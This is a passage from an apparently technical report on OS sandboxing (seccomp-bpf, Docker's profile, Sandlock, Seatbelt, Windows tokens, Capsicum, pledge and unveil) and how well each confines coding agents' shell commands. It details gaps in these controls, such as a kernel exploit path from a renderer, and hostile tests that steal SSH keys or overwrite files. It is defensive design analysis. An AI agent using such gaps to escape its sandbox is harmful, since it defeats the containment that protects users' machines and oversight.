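Chromium also has separate policies for more than a dozen kinds of process, so a renderer doesn't have to be allowed a call that only the audio process needs. When a renderer starts, Chromium tests the filter by trying to change the permissions of a nonexistent file descriptor. If the error comes from the kernel's ordinary check instead of the filter, the renderer stops. Debug versions also try to open `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts.

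### Running a test suite

Suppose a coding agent on Ana's Linux computer runs `pytest`, a common tool for testing Python code. Bash starts Python, which opens its own modules and then lists the project's folders to find the tests. pytest checks the terminal's width to lay out its results. One of Ana's tests starts a small server in the background and connects to it. If a test fails, the agent may rerun it under a debugger.

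| Step | System call | Chromium renderer | Docker's default profile | Codex, network off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start Bash, Python or a helper | `execve` | Error | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create a child process | `clone` or `fork` | Error | Allowed, but not in new namespaces | Allowed |
| Open a module or source file | `openat` | Error | Allowed | Allowed |
| List a folder | `getdents64` | Error | Allowed | Allowed |
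| Find the current folder | `getcwd` | Error | Allowed | Allowed |
| Get the terminal's width | `ioctl` | Crash | Allowed | Allowed |
| Put a background server in its own session | `setsid` | Crash | Allowed | Allowed |
| Connect to the server | `connect` | Error | Allowed | Refused |
| Rerun tests when a file changes | `inotify_add_watch` | Crash | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attach a debugger | `ptrace` | Crash | Allowed since Linux 4.8 | Refused |
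| Print the results | `write` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Chromium's developers couldn't fix this by adding a few exceptions to the filter. A shell needs the calls in the first five rows to work, and a filter that allowed them would no longer stop a hijacked process from starting programs or opening files by name. Chromium's 2012 announcement gives inotify, the Linux feature that reports changes to files, as an example of something renderers can do without, but many development tools use it to rebuild a project each time the developer saves a file.

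Codex's much looser filter also blocks some of this work. Ana's server test and the debugger both fail under it unless the model gets permission to run them outside the sandbox.

### Two writes that look the same

Agent makers want a rule such as "write only inside the project", but a seccomp-bpf filter can't express it. Suppose one test writes a report to `/home/ana/shop/report.xml`, while a malicious test overwrites `/home/ana/Documents/tax.pdf`. With made-up memory addresses, the filter would receive the following:

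| Value | Report | Tax return |
|---|---|---|
| System call number | 257 (`openat`) | 257 (`openat`) |
| Starting folder | -100 (the current folder) | -100 (the current folder) |
| Address of the file name | 0x7f3a10c04e20 | 0x7f3a10c05b90 |
| Options | 0x241 (write, create if missing, empty first) | 0x241 (write, create if missing, empty first) |
| Permissions for a new file | 0666 | 0666 |

Only the addresses differ, and they depend on where each program stored the name. The filter can read the options, so it could stop a program from opening any file for writing with this call, but it can't allow the report and refuse the tax return.

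Even if the filter could read a file's name, the name wouldn't be enough to identify the file. `report.xml` means different files in different folders, and a symbolic link inside the project can lead to a tax return outside it. The kernel has to follow the whole path to determine which file the program will change. Bubblewrap's read-only mounts and Landlock's rules take effect after the kernel has done this, which is why agents use them to restrict file access. A renderer's filter avoids the problem by refusing every call that opens a file by name.

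### Deriving a filter from a program

Several research groups have tried to generate filters automatically. The simplest method is to run a program, record its system calls and allow only those. But a recording misses calls that the program makes only in rare situations, and the program fails when it needs one. Analyzing the program's code can find calls that no test run triggered, but it tends to allow too many. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the excess to function calls whose destination is known only at run time.

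In *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020) describe Chestnut, a tool they built to generate filters by analysing either a program's source code or its compiled file. Nearly every program uses the standard C library, which contains almost all system calls, so Chestnut must first determine which parts of the library a program can reach. Across 18 widely used programs, including Git, the source-code version blocked an average of 302 system calls (86.5%) and the compiled-file version 288 (82.5%). A web server ran under one of these filters for six months without crashing. The filters would also have prevented attacks through more than 62% of 175 known kernel bugs.

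These filters allow fewer calls than a renderer's, but some allow `execve`, which a renderer's filter always blocks. The number of calls therefore doesn't show what a process can do with them. The source-code version left an average program with fewer than 50 calls, about half as many as a renderer has, but could block `execve` in only half of the 18 programs. The compiled-file version blocked it in 14, so the two versions gave different results for at least five programs. In those cases, either one filter was looser than necessary or the other blocked a call the program might need.

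A shell is harder still to filter because every process it starts inherits its filter and can only tighten it. Bash itself may need few system calls, but its filter has to allow whatever Git, a compiler or a database might need later. An interpreter such as Python is hard to filter for a similar reason. Its modules can make a very wide range of system calls, and analyzing Python in advance can't show which ones a script will use if the model hasn't written it yet.

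*SysXCHG* (Gaidis, Atlidakis and Kemerlis, 2023) avoids filter inheritance by replacing the filter each time a process starts a different program, so Bash could have a short list of allowed calls while Git has its own. It slowed real-world programs in a benchmark suite by at most 1.71%. This would suit a shell well, but it requires a modified Linux kernel and a filter stored inside each program's file, and an agent maker can't expect either on a developer's laptop. It would also leave the interpreter problem unsolved, since every Python script would get the same filter.

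Other systems change the filter as a program moves between stages of its work. According to *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a review of cloud security, SPEAKER separates the calls a container needs to start from those it needs afterwards, and removed more than half of the calls for data-store containers. *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) switches filters at points in a program's code that a developer has marked, without changing the program or the kernel. Both methods suit a server that starts up once and then does the same work for months. A shell controlled by a model has no fixed stages, and its developer can't mark the point where the model will decide to install a package.

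### Docker's default profile

A single loose filter can instead cover almost every program. Docker applies one to its containers by default and describes it as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. Like Chromium's policy, it lists the calls it allows and refuses the rest, but it returns an error where Chromium might crash the process.

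Docker blocks some system calls because they affect things that namespaces don't isolate, such as the computer's clock and the kernel's store of cryptographic keys, which all containers share. Other blocked calls load code into the kernel, mount file systems or create new namespaces. The ban on new namespaces is one reason Bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code usually use for sandboxing on Linux, can fail inside a container.

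Docker has also blocked calls after attackers or researchers found a way to exploit them. One of these calls had let programs escape from containers. Docker later blocked io_uring, the interface for batches of operations, because bugs in it also allowed escapes. In 2026 it stopped containers from creating a type of socket that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions, after a bug there let a process gain extra privileges (CVE-2026-31431). A filter can enforce this rule because the socket's type is a plain number, unlike a file name.

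Programmers can do most of their ordinary work without the 44 calls this profile blocks, as many already do when they build and test software in containers. An agent's harness could block a similar list with little disruption if it applied the filter after Bubblewrap had created the namespaces. This would improve security only modestly, because more than 250 calls remain open in a Docker container, by Zhan and colleagues' count, and some of them have a history of exploitable bugs.

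### A supervisor for decisions at run time

Some sensible rules for an agent depend on information that exists only while a command runs. For example, installing a project's packages needs the network, but running its tests afterwards may not. *Sandlock*, the sandbox from May 2026 that can wrap each of an agent's commands, divides such rules between the kernel and a supervisor process.

The kernel enforces Sandlock's fixed rules. Landlock limits which folders the program can read and write, and a seccomp filter refuses certain calls outright. For decisions that depend on a call's arguments, Sandlock uses seccomp's notify verdict, which makes the program wait while the supervisor decides. The harness can supply its own function for these decisions. For example, the function could withdraw network access for the rest of the command when the test runner starts.

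A supervisor of this kind has to deal with arguments that change after it has checked them. A hostile program could request a connection to an approved address and have another thread overwrite the address during the check. If the supervisor then let the call proceed, the kernel would read the new address. Sandlock's supervisor instead copies the address once and checks the copy. It then duplicates the program's socket and uses the copied address to make the connection itself, so the kernel doesn't read the address from the program's memory again.

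This doesn't work for `execve`, because a process has to replace itself with the new program. Instead, Sandlock pauses every thread and process that could change the arguments, reads them, and then lets the call continue. If it can't pause them all, perhaps because the system restricts `ptrace`, it refuses the call. File names never reach the harness's function, since Landlock already handles files without this risk.

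Sandlock's developers don't treat a program's name as a security boundary, because a rule that looks for `curl`, a common download tool, does nothing against a renamed copy. They suggest using the name only as a signal to tighten limits that the kernel enforces.

On a laptop-class computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run it. A database handled as many requests under Sandlock as without a sandbox, within the margin of error. Supervision raised the median round trip for a small network message from 20 to 55 microseconds, which a developer wouldn't notice next to a model's response time.

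pytest, make, Node.js and Python all ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders, so a supervisor doesn't have to break ordinary tools. The evidence for its security is thinner. Sandlock gave the right result in all ten of its developers' checks, but these were scripted cases, such as reading a file inside or outside the permitted folders, rather than attacks on the supervisor itself.

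### How much of the kernel a command can reach

Even the short list of system calls allowed to a renderer exposes more of the kernel than the browser needs. *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes an attack by a researcher at Project Zero, Google's security research team. Unix sockets have an obscure feature that lets a program send a single byte ahead of the rest of its data. Chrome never used it, but the renderer's filter allowed programs to send data without checking the option that turns the feature on. A sequence of eight system calls could trigger a memory bug in Linux 6.9 and later. The researcher used the bug to build a working exploit that takes an attacker from control of a renderer to control of the kernel.

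Chrome now blocks the feature in renderers. The researcher lists three similar earlier cases, in which an option to an ordinary call such as `pipe2` led to rarely used and less reliable kernel code. Filters can check such options only if the people writing them know the options exist.

Codex's filter would probably not have stopped this attack on an affected kernel. It allows pairs of connected sockets, which build tools need, and `sendmsg`, which can send the byte. An agent's command can also reach large parts of the kernel that a renderer can't, including the code that resolves file names, loads programs and watches folders for changes. Codex's short list of blocked calls also omits most of the calls that Docker blocks, although the kernel's own permission checks stop an ordinary user from making some of them.

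| | Chromium renderer | Docker's default profile | Codex, network off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls available | About 100, with arguments checked for about 30 | More than 250 | All but a short list |
| Calls that Linux adds later | Refused | Refused | Allowed |

A hostile program that takes over the kernel escapes every other limit, including the network block that protects the secrets Codex lets commands read. A package's install script can attack the kernel directly, without needing a browser bug first, and has far more system calls available to it than a renderer does.

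Zhan and colleagues report that IBM's Nabla containers need only seven system calls, because a library inside each container does much of the kernel's work. However, every program has to be recompiled to use that library, so the containers can't run the tools already on a developer's machine as they are. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel bugs, and its developers recommend a small virtual machine with its own kernel for hostile code from many users on one machine.

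## Which of these mechanisms did browser makers bring about?

Browser makers deserve most of the credit for seccomp-bpf, which Google's engineers spent three years trying to get into Linux so that Chrome could use it. But Microsoft had built restricted tokens, and Apple had built Seatbelt, before Google released Chrome. Most of the Linux tools that control which files an agent can see came from work on containers and desktop apps. Chrome's sandbox made all of these mechanisms well known, and people often credit browser makers with inventing them.

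### Four system calls for rented computers

Seccomp began in 2005, when Andrea Arcangeli, a Linux developer, wanted to let people rent out their computers' processing power through a service called CPUShare. *Seccomp and sandboxing* (Corbet, 2009) explains that the owners would need strong assurance that a stranger's program couldn't reach the rest of the machine. Arcangeli therefore added a mode, now known as strict mode, in which a process could make only four system calls: `read`, `write`, `exit` and `sigreturn`, which ends the handling of a signal. The kernel killed the process if it tried any other call.

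A program had to open its files before entering strict mode, which didn't allow the `open` system call. A 2007 change to the interface let a process make a system call to check whether it was in strict mode, but if it was, the kernel killed it for making the call (Kerrisk, 2015, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*).

CPUShare never became popular, but seccomp stayed in the kernel. In February 2009, after a security hole turned up in seccomp, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wondered whether anybody used it. Corbet thinks probably nobody did, but Google was hoping to.

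### Running Chrome in strict mode

At that time Google had finished Chrome's sandbox only for Windows. Adam Langley, a Chrome engineer, complained in ImperialViolet's *Linux sandboxing with LSMSB* (2009) that the first Linux test version had no sandbox, while the Mac team kept praising its own.

A renderer looked promising for strict mode because it could work without its own files or network connections. ImperialViolet (2009) describes how a renderer could draw pages through shared memory and exchange other data with the browser process over a socket. But a renderer also has to allocate memory and start threads, which strict mode's four permitted calls can't do.

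Langley's colleague Markus Gutschke got around this with a monitor process outside the sandbox. The confined process sent the monitor a description of each extra system call it needed, and the monitor checked the arguments and made the call for it. Gutschke valued strict mode because its one rule was easy to verify, but conceded that delegating most calls was "slow and rather awkward".

Chromium offered this sandbox as an optional second layer before seccomp-bpf replaced it. Google now describes the old code as "basically a complicated hack" to allow more than the original four system calls.

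### Two years of rejected proposals

Chrome's developers wanted to choose the permitted calls themselves. In 2009 Langley proposed a second seccomp mode in a patch that added only 194 lines. A process would give the kernel a list of bits, and each bit would allow or refuse one system call.

Ingo Molnar, a senior kernel developer, wanted a more flexible scheme and suggested reusing the filters in ftrace, a tool that records what the kernel does, because they could also check a call's arguments. For example, a filter could let a process read only from its standard input. James Morris, another kernel developer, objected that people were again designing a security scheme "on the fly" without working out which attacks it had to stop.

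Little happened with the idea until April 2011, when Will Drewry, who worked on Chrome OS, posted a version of what Molnar had suggested. Edge (2011), in *Expanding seccomp*, reports that Drewry's version pleased Molnar and interested developers of containers and of QEMU, which runs virtual machines. But it worked only for system calls that ftrace could already record.

Molnar then asked for a broader design based on perf, the kernel's performance-measuring tool, and Drewry wrote a prototype. Two other maintainers, Peter Zijlstra and Thomas Gleixner, said they would reject any patch that let perf or ftrace do more than observe.

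Drewry went back to the earlier version. Torvalds had doubted that the feature would find real users, but he dropped his objection after Drewry explained Chromium's plans and developers of other projects said they would use it too. Molnar still wouldn't take the patches through the part of the kernel he helped maintain unless they did the larger job, which Zijlstra and Gleixner had promised to block. Edge (2011) reports in *Seccomp filters* that Drewry called this a catch-22.

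### Reusing the packet filter

On 11 January 2012 Drewry posted a design that reused BPF, a packet-filtering language from 1992, and did not involve the tracing tools. Drewry (2012), in *dynamic seccomp policies (using BPF filters)*, gives two main reasons for using BPF: Linux already let ordinary programs supply BPF filters, and kernel developers had spent years making them fast.

Ftrace's filters could also compare text, so a programmer could have used them for the unsafe file-name checks described in the Linux section. BPF filters can't express such checks. Drewry later wished that the first patch had taken this approach.

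The filters also needed protection against the attack on setuid programs described in the Linux section, so Andy Lutomirski, a developer outside Google, wrote the no_new_privs flag. *Add PR_{GET,SET}_NO_NEW_PRIVS to prevent execve from granting privs* (Lutomirski, 2012) gives the seccomp patches as the first reason for the flag, but also suggests that it could make some operations safe for ordinary users, such as changing a process's root directory. The flag could break existing programs. Cook (2012) shows in *keeping your process unprivileged* that `ping`, which tests network connections, failed under the flag because it relied on setuid to get the access it needed.

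Ubuntu included the filters in a test release in March 2012. They reached the main Linux kernel in July, with version 3.5 (Kerrisk, 2023, *System Programming for Linux Containers*). Chrome's developers put them into a test version by September, and the Chromium Blog announced them for the stable version in November.

Chrome's engineers also influenced how the filters worked. One of them, who wrote *Introducing Chrome's next-generation Linux sandbox*, suggested to Drewry that a refused call should send the process a signal, because third-party libraries would otherwise break. Chrome's handler for refused calls, which can pass them to a broker, depends on that signal.

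Google therefore has a strong claim to credit for seccomp-bpf, since its engineers did most of the work and wanted it for their browser and operating system. But other programs also helped them persuade Torvalds. Drewry's list of intended users included OpenSSH, which had split its server into two processes years before Chrome, and vsftpd, a file-transfer server. Docker had joined them by 2015.

### Windows had most of the parts in 2000

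Restricted tokens and job objects both shipped with Windows 2000, eight years before Chrome. In *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 1*, Microsoft engineer David LeBlanc traces the tokens to SAFER, a "somewhat failed" attempt to sandbox general-purpose programs on the same desktop as everything else. LeBlanc concludes that a sandbox can be a serious security boundary only if the program inside it is written with the sandbox's limits in mind.

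Chromium's developers could follow that advice, but Codex's developers had to use restricted tokens for much the same kind of program that had caused trouble for SAFER. Codex's private desktop removes one of the problems LeBlanc identified.

Microsoft had also combined these mechanisms before Google did. In 2007 it released MOICE, which converted old Office documents in an isolated process because a malicious document could exploit a bug in the code that read it. Black Hat's *Practical Sandboxing* (2007), a summary of a conference talk on MOICE, lists restricted tokens, job objects and desktop changes as the main parts of MOICE's sandbox. Chrome used the same three in September 2008.

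A Microsoft blogger noticed the resemblance on the day Chrome came out and suspected Google had borrowed from LeBlanc. According to an update to Microsoft's *On Chromium and Practical Windows Sandboxing* (2008), Chrome's designers replied that they hadn't seen LeBlanc's work, and they added it to their paper's references. Their account is plausible, since Microsoft's instructions for restricted tokens already recommended a separate desktop.

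MOICE even used a synthetic SID, as Codex does, to give the sandbox an identity that no real user has. Microsoft's *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 3* describes how a tester found that a confined process could switch back to the user's desktop and attack other programs there. LeBlanc's colleague John Lambert made up a random SID, added it to the token's restricting SIDs, and denied that SID access to the user's desktop.

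Browsers played a larger part in the later Windows mechanisms. Microsoft introduced integrity levels with Windows Vista and used them in Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, which ran the browser at low integrity. *Getting out of Jail* (2007) examines ways to escape it. Vista also used integrity levels to stop less trusted programs from sending certain window messages to more trusted ones, so the browser was an important early use of integrity levels but probably not the only reason Microsoft introduced them.

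Microsoft introduced AppContainer in Windows 8 in 2012, mainly for apps from the new Windows Store. Internet Explorer 10 used it for a stricter version of Protected Mode. Windows 8 also introduced the switch that blocks win32k calls. Chrome later adopted this switch for its renderers, but it's unclear whether Microsoft added it with browsers in mind.

### Seatbelt came before Chrome on the Mac

Apple released Seatbelt with Mac OS X Leopard in October 2007. Hubbard, an Apple director, gives the date in the talk *Mac OS X*. One early use was to confine background services. That same month, lemonodor's *Sexprs in Leopard* (2007) reprinted a profile that Apple had written for them. The file already included a warning that its rules were a private interface and could change without notice.

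Apple's Seatbelt was already about 20 months old when Google released the first test version of Chrome for the Mac in June 2009. Smith and Grunberg (2009), in *Danger*, told everyone except developers not to download that version. Chromium Blog's *Google Chrome, Sandboxing, and Mac OS X* (2009) describes Seatbelt as a convenience that Apple had already supplied. Starting the sandbox on the Mac took one function call, whereas the Windows version needed more than 100 source files.

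Seatbelt is built as a kernel module on the TrustedBSD MAC Framework, which lets developers add their own access rules to the kernel. Watson, Morrison and colleagues developed the framework for FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, and described it in *The TrustedBSD MAC Framework* (2003). Watson explains in *New approaches to operating system security extensibility* (2012) that no single policy would suit phone makers, antivirus companies and others, because they needed different rules.

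Watson also wanted to avoid the gap between check and use that weakened security tools based on intercepting system calls. The framework closes that gap by making its checks work with the kernel's own locks. Apple later used the framework in both Mac OS X and iOS. On the Mac, Chrome contributed the Seatbelt rules that Codex and other agents copied.

### Containers, desktop apps and Landlock

Linux developers built user namespaces for containers. Eric Biederman led much of this work, and in 2013 Linux 3.8 let ordinary users create these namespaces. Chromium later switched to them.

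Bubblewrap comes from Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop apps on Linux. Flatpak's developers needed a small program to start each app with a limited view of the computer, and they turned theirs into a separate tool in 2016. This helps explain why Bubblewrap suits coding agents, since an agent's harness, like Flatpak, has to start programs that other people wrote.

Mickaël Salaün first proposed Landlock in 2016, and it entered Linux with version 5.13 in 2021. It wasn't a browser project, but Salaün named seccomp-bpf and Seatbelt among its inspirations, so Chrome had some indirect influence through seccomp-bpf.

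The last column of this table rates the claim that browser makers brought each mechanism about.

| Mechanism | First purpose | The browser's part | Present use by agents | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tokens | Microsoft's SAFER sandbox | Chrome made them well known | Codex | Very weak |
| Job objects | Limits on groups of Windows processes | Chrome used an existing feature | Some limits in MXC | Very weak |
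| Integrity levels | Separating more and less trusted programs | Internet Explorer was an early user | Gemini CLI | Moderate |
| AppContainer | Windows Store apps | Internet Explorer 10 was an early user | MXC | Weak to moderate |
| Win32k block | Reducing the kernel's attack surface | Chrome became a major user | Optional in MXC | Uncertain |
| Seatbelt | Confining programs on Mac OS X | Chrome supplied rules that others copied | Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Zed | Very weak for the mechanism, strong for Codex's rules |
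| Seccomp strict mode | Renting out processing power | Google tried to run Chrome under it | None among the agents described here | None |
| Seccomp-bpf | Reducing the kernel's attack surface | Google's engineers proposed and wrote it | Codex, and optionally Claude Code | Strong |
| no_new_privs | Making seccomp filters safe for ordinary users | Chrome created much of the need | Set before an ordinary process installs a filter | Moderate, through seccomp-bpf |
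| User namespaces | Containers | Chrome adopted them later | Codex and Claude Code, through Bubblewrap | Very weak |
| Bubblewrap | Flatpak's desktop apps | None known | Codex, Claude Code and Zed | None |
| Landlock | Letting ordinary programs restrict themselves | Some influence through seccomp-bpf | Codex as a fallback, and Sandlock | Weak |

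## Would Capsicum, pledge and unveil suit coding agents better?

FreeBSD and OpenBSD, two free operating systems descended from Unix, let a program give up its own rights with a few lines of code. FreeBSD does this through Capsicum, and OpenBSD through two system calls, pledge and unveil. These features suit a browser's renderer and would suit a coding agent's harness. They are much less suited to the commands the harness runs, because they work best in programs whose developers have adapted the code to use them.

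### A reference that carries its own rights

Capsicum is based on capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a file, with the right to perform certain operations on it. A process can't forge one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which uses a model by the computer scientists Dennis and Van Horn, lists the ways a process can get one. For example, its creator can grant it some of the creator's own capabilities, or another holder can pass it one. In a system built entirely on capabilities, a process has no other source of authority.

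Under ambient authority, the line-counting script from the first section could open an SSH key just by naming it. In a capability system, the developer's shell would give the script a reference to the project folder, and the script could reach nothing else, even if it knew the key's name.

Unix file descriptors come close to this. A process can't forge one, but it can inherit one or receive it from another process. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Capsicum* that descriptors carry very broad rights. A process with a read-only descriptor can still try to change the file's permissions through it. It can also open other files by name, regardless of which descriptors it holds.

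### Capability mode

Robert Watson, who had earlier worked on the framework beneath Seatbelt, developed Capsicum with colleagues at Cambridge and Google. A process calls `cap_enter` to switch to capability mode, where it can't use system-wide names such as file paths, process IDs and network addresses. Every program it starts inherits the mode, and no process can switch it off.

The process can still use the descriptors it holds, including descriptors for folders. If descriptor 4 stands for /lib, for example, the kernel treats three requests as follows:

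```
openat(4, "libc.so.7")        allowed
openat(4, "../etc/passwd")    refused
openat(4, "/etc/passwd")      refused
```

The 2010 version of Capsicum refused every path that contained "..", even a harmless one. A looser check could have refused ".." only when it would take a process outside its folder, but two cooperating processes could have defeated that check by moving folders during the lookup.

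Capsicum also attaches rights to each descriptor. About 60 rights existed in 2010, and a process could remove rights from a descriptor but not add any. The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns a descriptor's number into a file, and it blocks file paths in the one function that looks them up. A seccomp-bpf filter receives only the address of a file name, but Capsicum does its check where the kernel is already following the path.

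Watson and colleagues first tried Capsicum on tcpdump, the network monitor. The program opens its source of network traffic and then decodes packets in a loop, where past bugs had been. Calling `cap_enter` just before the loop took two lines of code. However, tcpdump could still read what the user typed in the terminal, so they added a few lines to remove that right. tcpdump also could no longer look up computers' names, because the C library didn't open its network settings until the first lookup.

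FreeBSD later added brokers for such needs. The University of Cambridge's *Capsicum* page lists services that look up computer names and user accounts for confined programs. FreeBSD's *Capsicum* manual describes a library that can also open network connections for these programs and open files the user named on the command line.

### Chromium in 100 lines

FreeBSD's version of Chromium had no sandbox, so Watson and colleagues built one. Chromium already ran renderers as separate processes and sent them fonts as open descriptors. The main change was to use a kind of shared memory that capability mode permits. About 100 more lines limited the renderer's descriptors and called `cap_enter`. The team then counted the code behind Chromium's other sandboxes:

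| Sandbox in 2010 | Lines of code or policy |
|---|---|
| Windows, restricted tokens | 22,350 |
| Linux, seccomp strict mode | 11,301 |
| Linux, setuid helper | 605 |
| macOS, Seatbelt | 560 |
| Linux, SELinux (rules set by an administrator) | 200 |
| FreeBSD, Capsicum | 100 |

A kernel feature made for this purpose clearly saved code. Most of the Windows code forwarded refused calls to the broker, and the strict-mode sandbox needed similar code. But the 100 lines for Capsicum relied on years of earlier work by Chromium's developers, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge, and the count excludes Capsicum's own kernel code.

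The count also doesn't measure how much each sandbox blocked. The SELinux policy was short, but it let renderers read everything in /etc. Some entries are out of date because Chromium has replaced its strict-mode sandbox with seccomp-bpf. The comparison also covers only one program, which was already split into processes, so it has little bearing on how much work it would take to sandbox a compiler or a shell.

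The code for sandboxing Chromium with Capsicum was short, but Gudka (2014), in *Status of sandbox/Capsicum support in the Chromium FreeBSD port*, noted that Chromium hadn't taken up the patches written by Watson, Gudka's supervisor. Daroussin (2016), in *Chromium sandboxing on FreeBSD*, added that FreeBSD hadn't either, and that its Chromium port already needed 395 patches to run. Daroussin, a FreeBSD developer who had stopped working on the port, blamed Google's Chrome team for being unfriendly to smaller systems.

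In 2023 sigsys offered a patch for FreeBSD's Chromium port, *www/chromium*, that added "rudimentary" Capsicum support for renderers. But the port's sandbox file from 2025 limits a renderer's memory and never enters capability mode. It is 211 lines long, about twice as long as the code that once confined the renderer. A Capsicum sandbox for Firefox is also unfinished, and a commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker asked its developer whether the work had been abandoned.

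### Promises and visible paths

OpenBSD's pledge has a simpler interface. The *PLEDGE(2)* manual page lists about three dozen groups of kernel operations, called promises. A program calls pledge with the names of the groups it will still need. `stdio` covers memory, timers and files that are already open, while `inet` covers internet connections. Later calls can only shorten the list. If the program tries an operation outside the list, the kernel normally kills it.

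Beck's *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD* gives the example of ntpd, which keeps the computer's clock right. It runs as three processes. One talks to time servers with the promises `stdio inet`, another looks up their names with `stdio dns`, and the third has `settime` so it can change the clock. An attacker who took over the first process couldn't set the clock directly or open any of the user's files.

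Pledge can allow or forbid reading files in general, while unveil limits which files a program can access. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, a program's first call hides the whole file system except for the path it names, and further calls add more paths. Each path has its own permissions: `r` for reading, `w` for writing, `x` for running programs, and `c` for creating and deleting. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule exists, so a program can make a project writable but keep its .git folder read-only. Landlock, the nearest Linux equivalent, can't make that kind of exception by itself.

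The two calls behave differently from Capsicum when a process starts another program. By default, the new program has no pledge, so a hijacked process that has kept the `exec` promise could start a shell without its pledge limits. To prevent this, pledge takes a second list, `execpromises`, which applies to the new program. Unveil has no such list, and according to OpenBSD's manual, a newly started program runs "without any unveils".

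### A renderer and a build command

OpenBSD applies both calls to Chromium. A 2025 copy of its code in FreeBSD's port confines a renderer with two lines:

```
unveil("/dev/null", "r");
pledge("stdio rpath flock prot_exec recvfd sendfd ps", NULL);
```

The first line hides every file except /dev/null. In the second, `rpath` permits opening files for reading, though only /dev/null is visible. `flock` permits file locks, which a database library needs, and `prot_exec` lets the JavaScript engine run machine code it has just generated. `recvfd` and `sendfd` let the renderer exchange open files with other processes, and `ps` lets it inspect the processes on the computer. The list doesn't include `unveil`, so the renderer can't make more paths visible.

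If a hostile page takes over one of Ana's renderers and tries to open her SSH key, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist. If the page tries to connect to the internet or start a shell, the kernel kills the renderer. openports.pl's *The www/chromium port* explains that the user then sees Chromium's "Oops" page in the tab and the system log records the forbidden call. Some browser extensions also cause such crashes.

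OpenBSD also limits the main browser process, which on most systems has the user's full rights. A settings file lists the paths the process can see, and Ana would have to add a folder such as /var/www/htdocs before she could open a page stored there.

Now suppose a coding agent on the same computer runs `make test` in Ana's project. The tests start a small server and connect to it, as in the earlier example. A harness could try this, with the last line shortened:

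```
unveil("/", "rx");
unveil("/dev/null", "rw");
unveil("/tmp", "rwxc");
unveil("/home/ana/shop", "rwxc");
unveil("/home/ana/shop/.git", "r");
pledge(NULL, "stdio rpath wpath cpath fattr flock getpw "
             "tty proc exec prot_exec inet dns error");
execve("/bin/sh", "make test");
```

| Permission | Renderer | Build command | Why the build needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rpath` | Yes, but only for /dev/null | Yes | To read source code, compilers and libraries |
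| `wpath` and `cpath` | No | Yes | To write, create and delete compiled files |
| `fattr` | No | Yes | To mark a new program as executable |
| `proc` and `exec` | No | Yes | To start compilers and tests |
| `inet` | No | Yes | To connect to the test server |
| `prot_exec` | Yes | Yes | To run engines such as Node.js |

The `error` promise is there because many OpenBSD tools call pledge themselves. If a tool requests promises the harness has ruled out, its pledge call would normally fail, and the tool might quit. With `error`, the kernel ignores the extra request and the tool continues. Forbidden system calls also return an error instead of killing the process, so the model can read the error.

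The policy's network restrictions are already weak because `inet` allows connections to a stranger's computer as well as to Ana's test server. A hostile test could therefore read her SSH key and send it to that stranger. The harness could hide the .ssh folder with one more line, but hiding every other secret on the disk would require knowing where each one is.

The last line causes a larger problem because, according to the manual, the five unveil rules disappear when the harness starts the shell. The shell keeps only the promises, and `wpath` and `cpath` apply to the whole disk. A hostile test could overwrite Ana's tax return, which even Codex's unelevated Windows sandbox would prevent. Much of what the promises still forbid, such as setting the clock or changing firewall rules, is forbidden to an ordinary user anyway.

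The harness would get more from pledge if it dropped `inet` and `dns` from its list of promises. The kernel would then block ordinary internet connections, though the server test would fail. The shorter list would also stop the command from reaching some kernel code. But it wouldn't keep the command's writes inside the project, which is half of what agent makers want from a sandbox.

*UNVEILRO(1)* describes a small tool that starts other programs with a read-only view of the disk, so some developers do use unveil this way. If the tool works as described, it depends on behaviour that OpenBSD's current manual doesn't guarantee. By default it also stops those programs from starting others, which would make most builds fail.

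### Programs that limit themselves

For a program's own developers, these interfaces have advantages over those in the earlier sections. The policy is a few words long and sits next to the code it describes. An ordinary user can apply it, whereas Codex's stronger Windows sandbox requires an administrator's permission. The program can also load its libraries and open its files first, then give up the right to do so again. Chromium uses LowerToken for this on Windows, but with far more code around it.

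Some evidence suggests that the work is manageable. In *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) counted uses of both calls over 19 OpenBSD releases. They found that adoption grew steadily, and concluded that sandboxing programs may be less troublesome than researchers have often suggested.

However, the people who made those changes control the source code of the whole operating system. In March 2026, OpenBSD withdrew `tmppath`, a pledge promise for temporary files (OpenBSD 2026). Its developers removed every use from the base system in two weeks and fixed the 18 outside programs that relied on it. An agent maker can't do that for every package a model might install. Even OpenBSD is still adding the calls one program at a time. Its *-current Changelog* from late 2026 lists half a dozen programs that had just gained pledge, unveil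 or both.

Adapting a program can also introduce mistakes. Watson and colleagues moved the compression code in gzip, a common file compressor, into a Capsicum sandbox. This added 409 lines, about 16%, and made each run roughly 2.4 milliseconds longer. The new version initially seemed faster than the old one because the code hadn't passed the user's chosen compression level to the sandboxed process.

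OpenBSD's *Unveil* presentation stresses that unveil isn't a wrapper to be "applied afterwards", and the manual says it is dangerous to hide parts of the disk from arbitrary programs, because they misbehave when files vanish. A harness that confines shell commands is this kind of wrapper.

The harness's own file tools are a better match for these systems. As the section on brokers described, Claude Cowork had to check for symbolic links that led out of an approved folder. With Capsicum, a harness could instead start a small helper in capability mode and give it one descriptor, for the folder the user picked. The kernel would refuse any edit outside that folder, even if the harness's check had a bug. On OpenBSD, the helper could unveil the same folder and use pledge to permanently give up the ability to start programs.

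### Running unmodified programs under Capsicum

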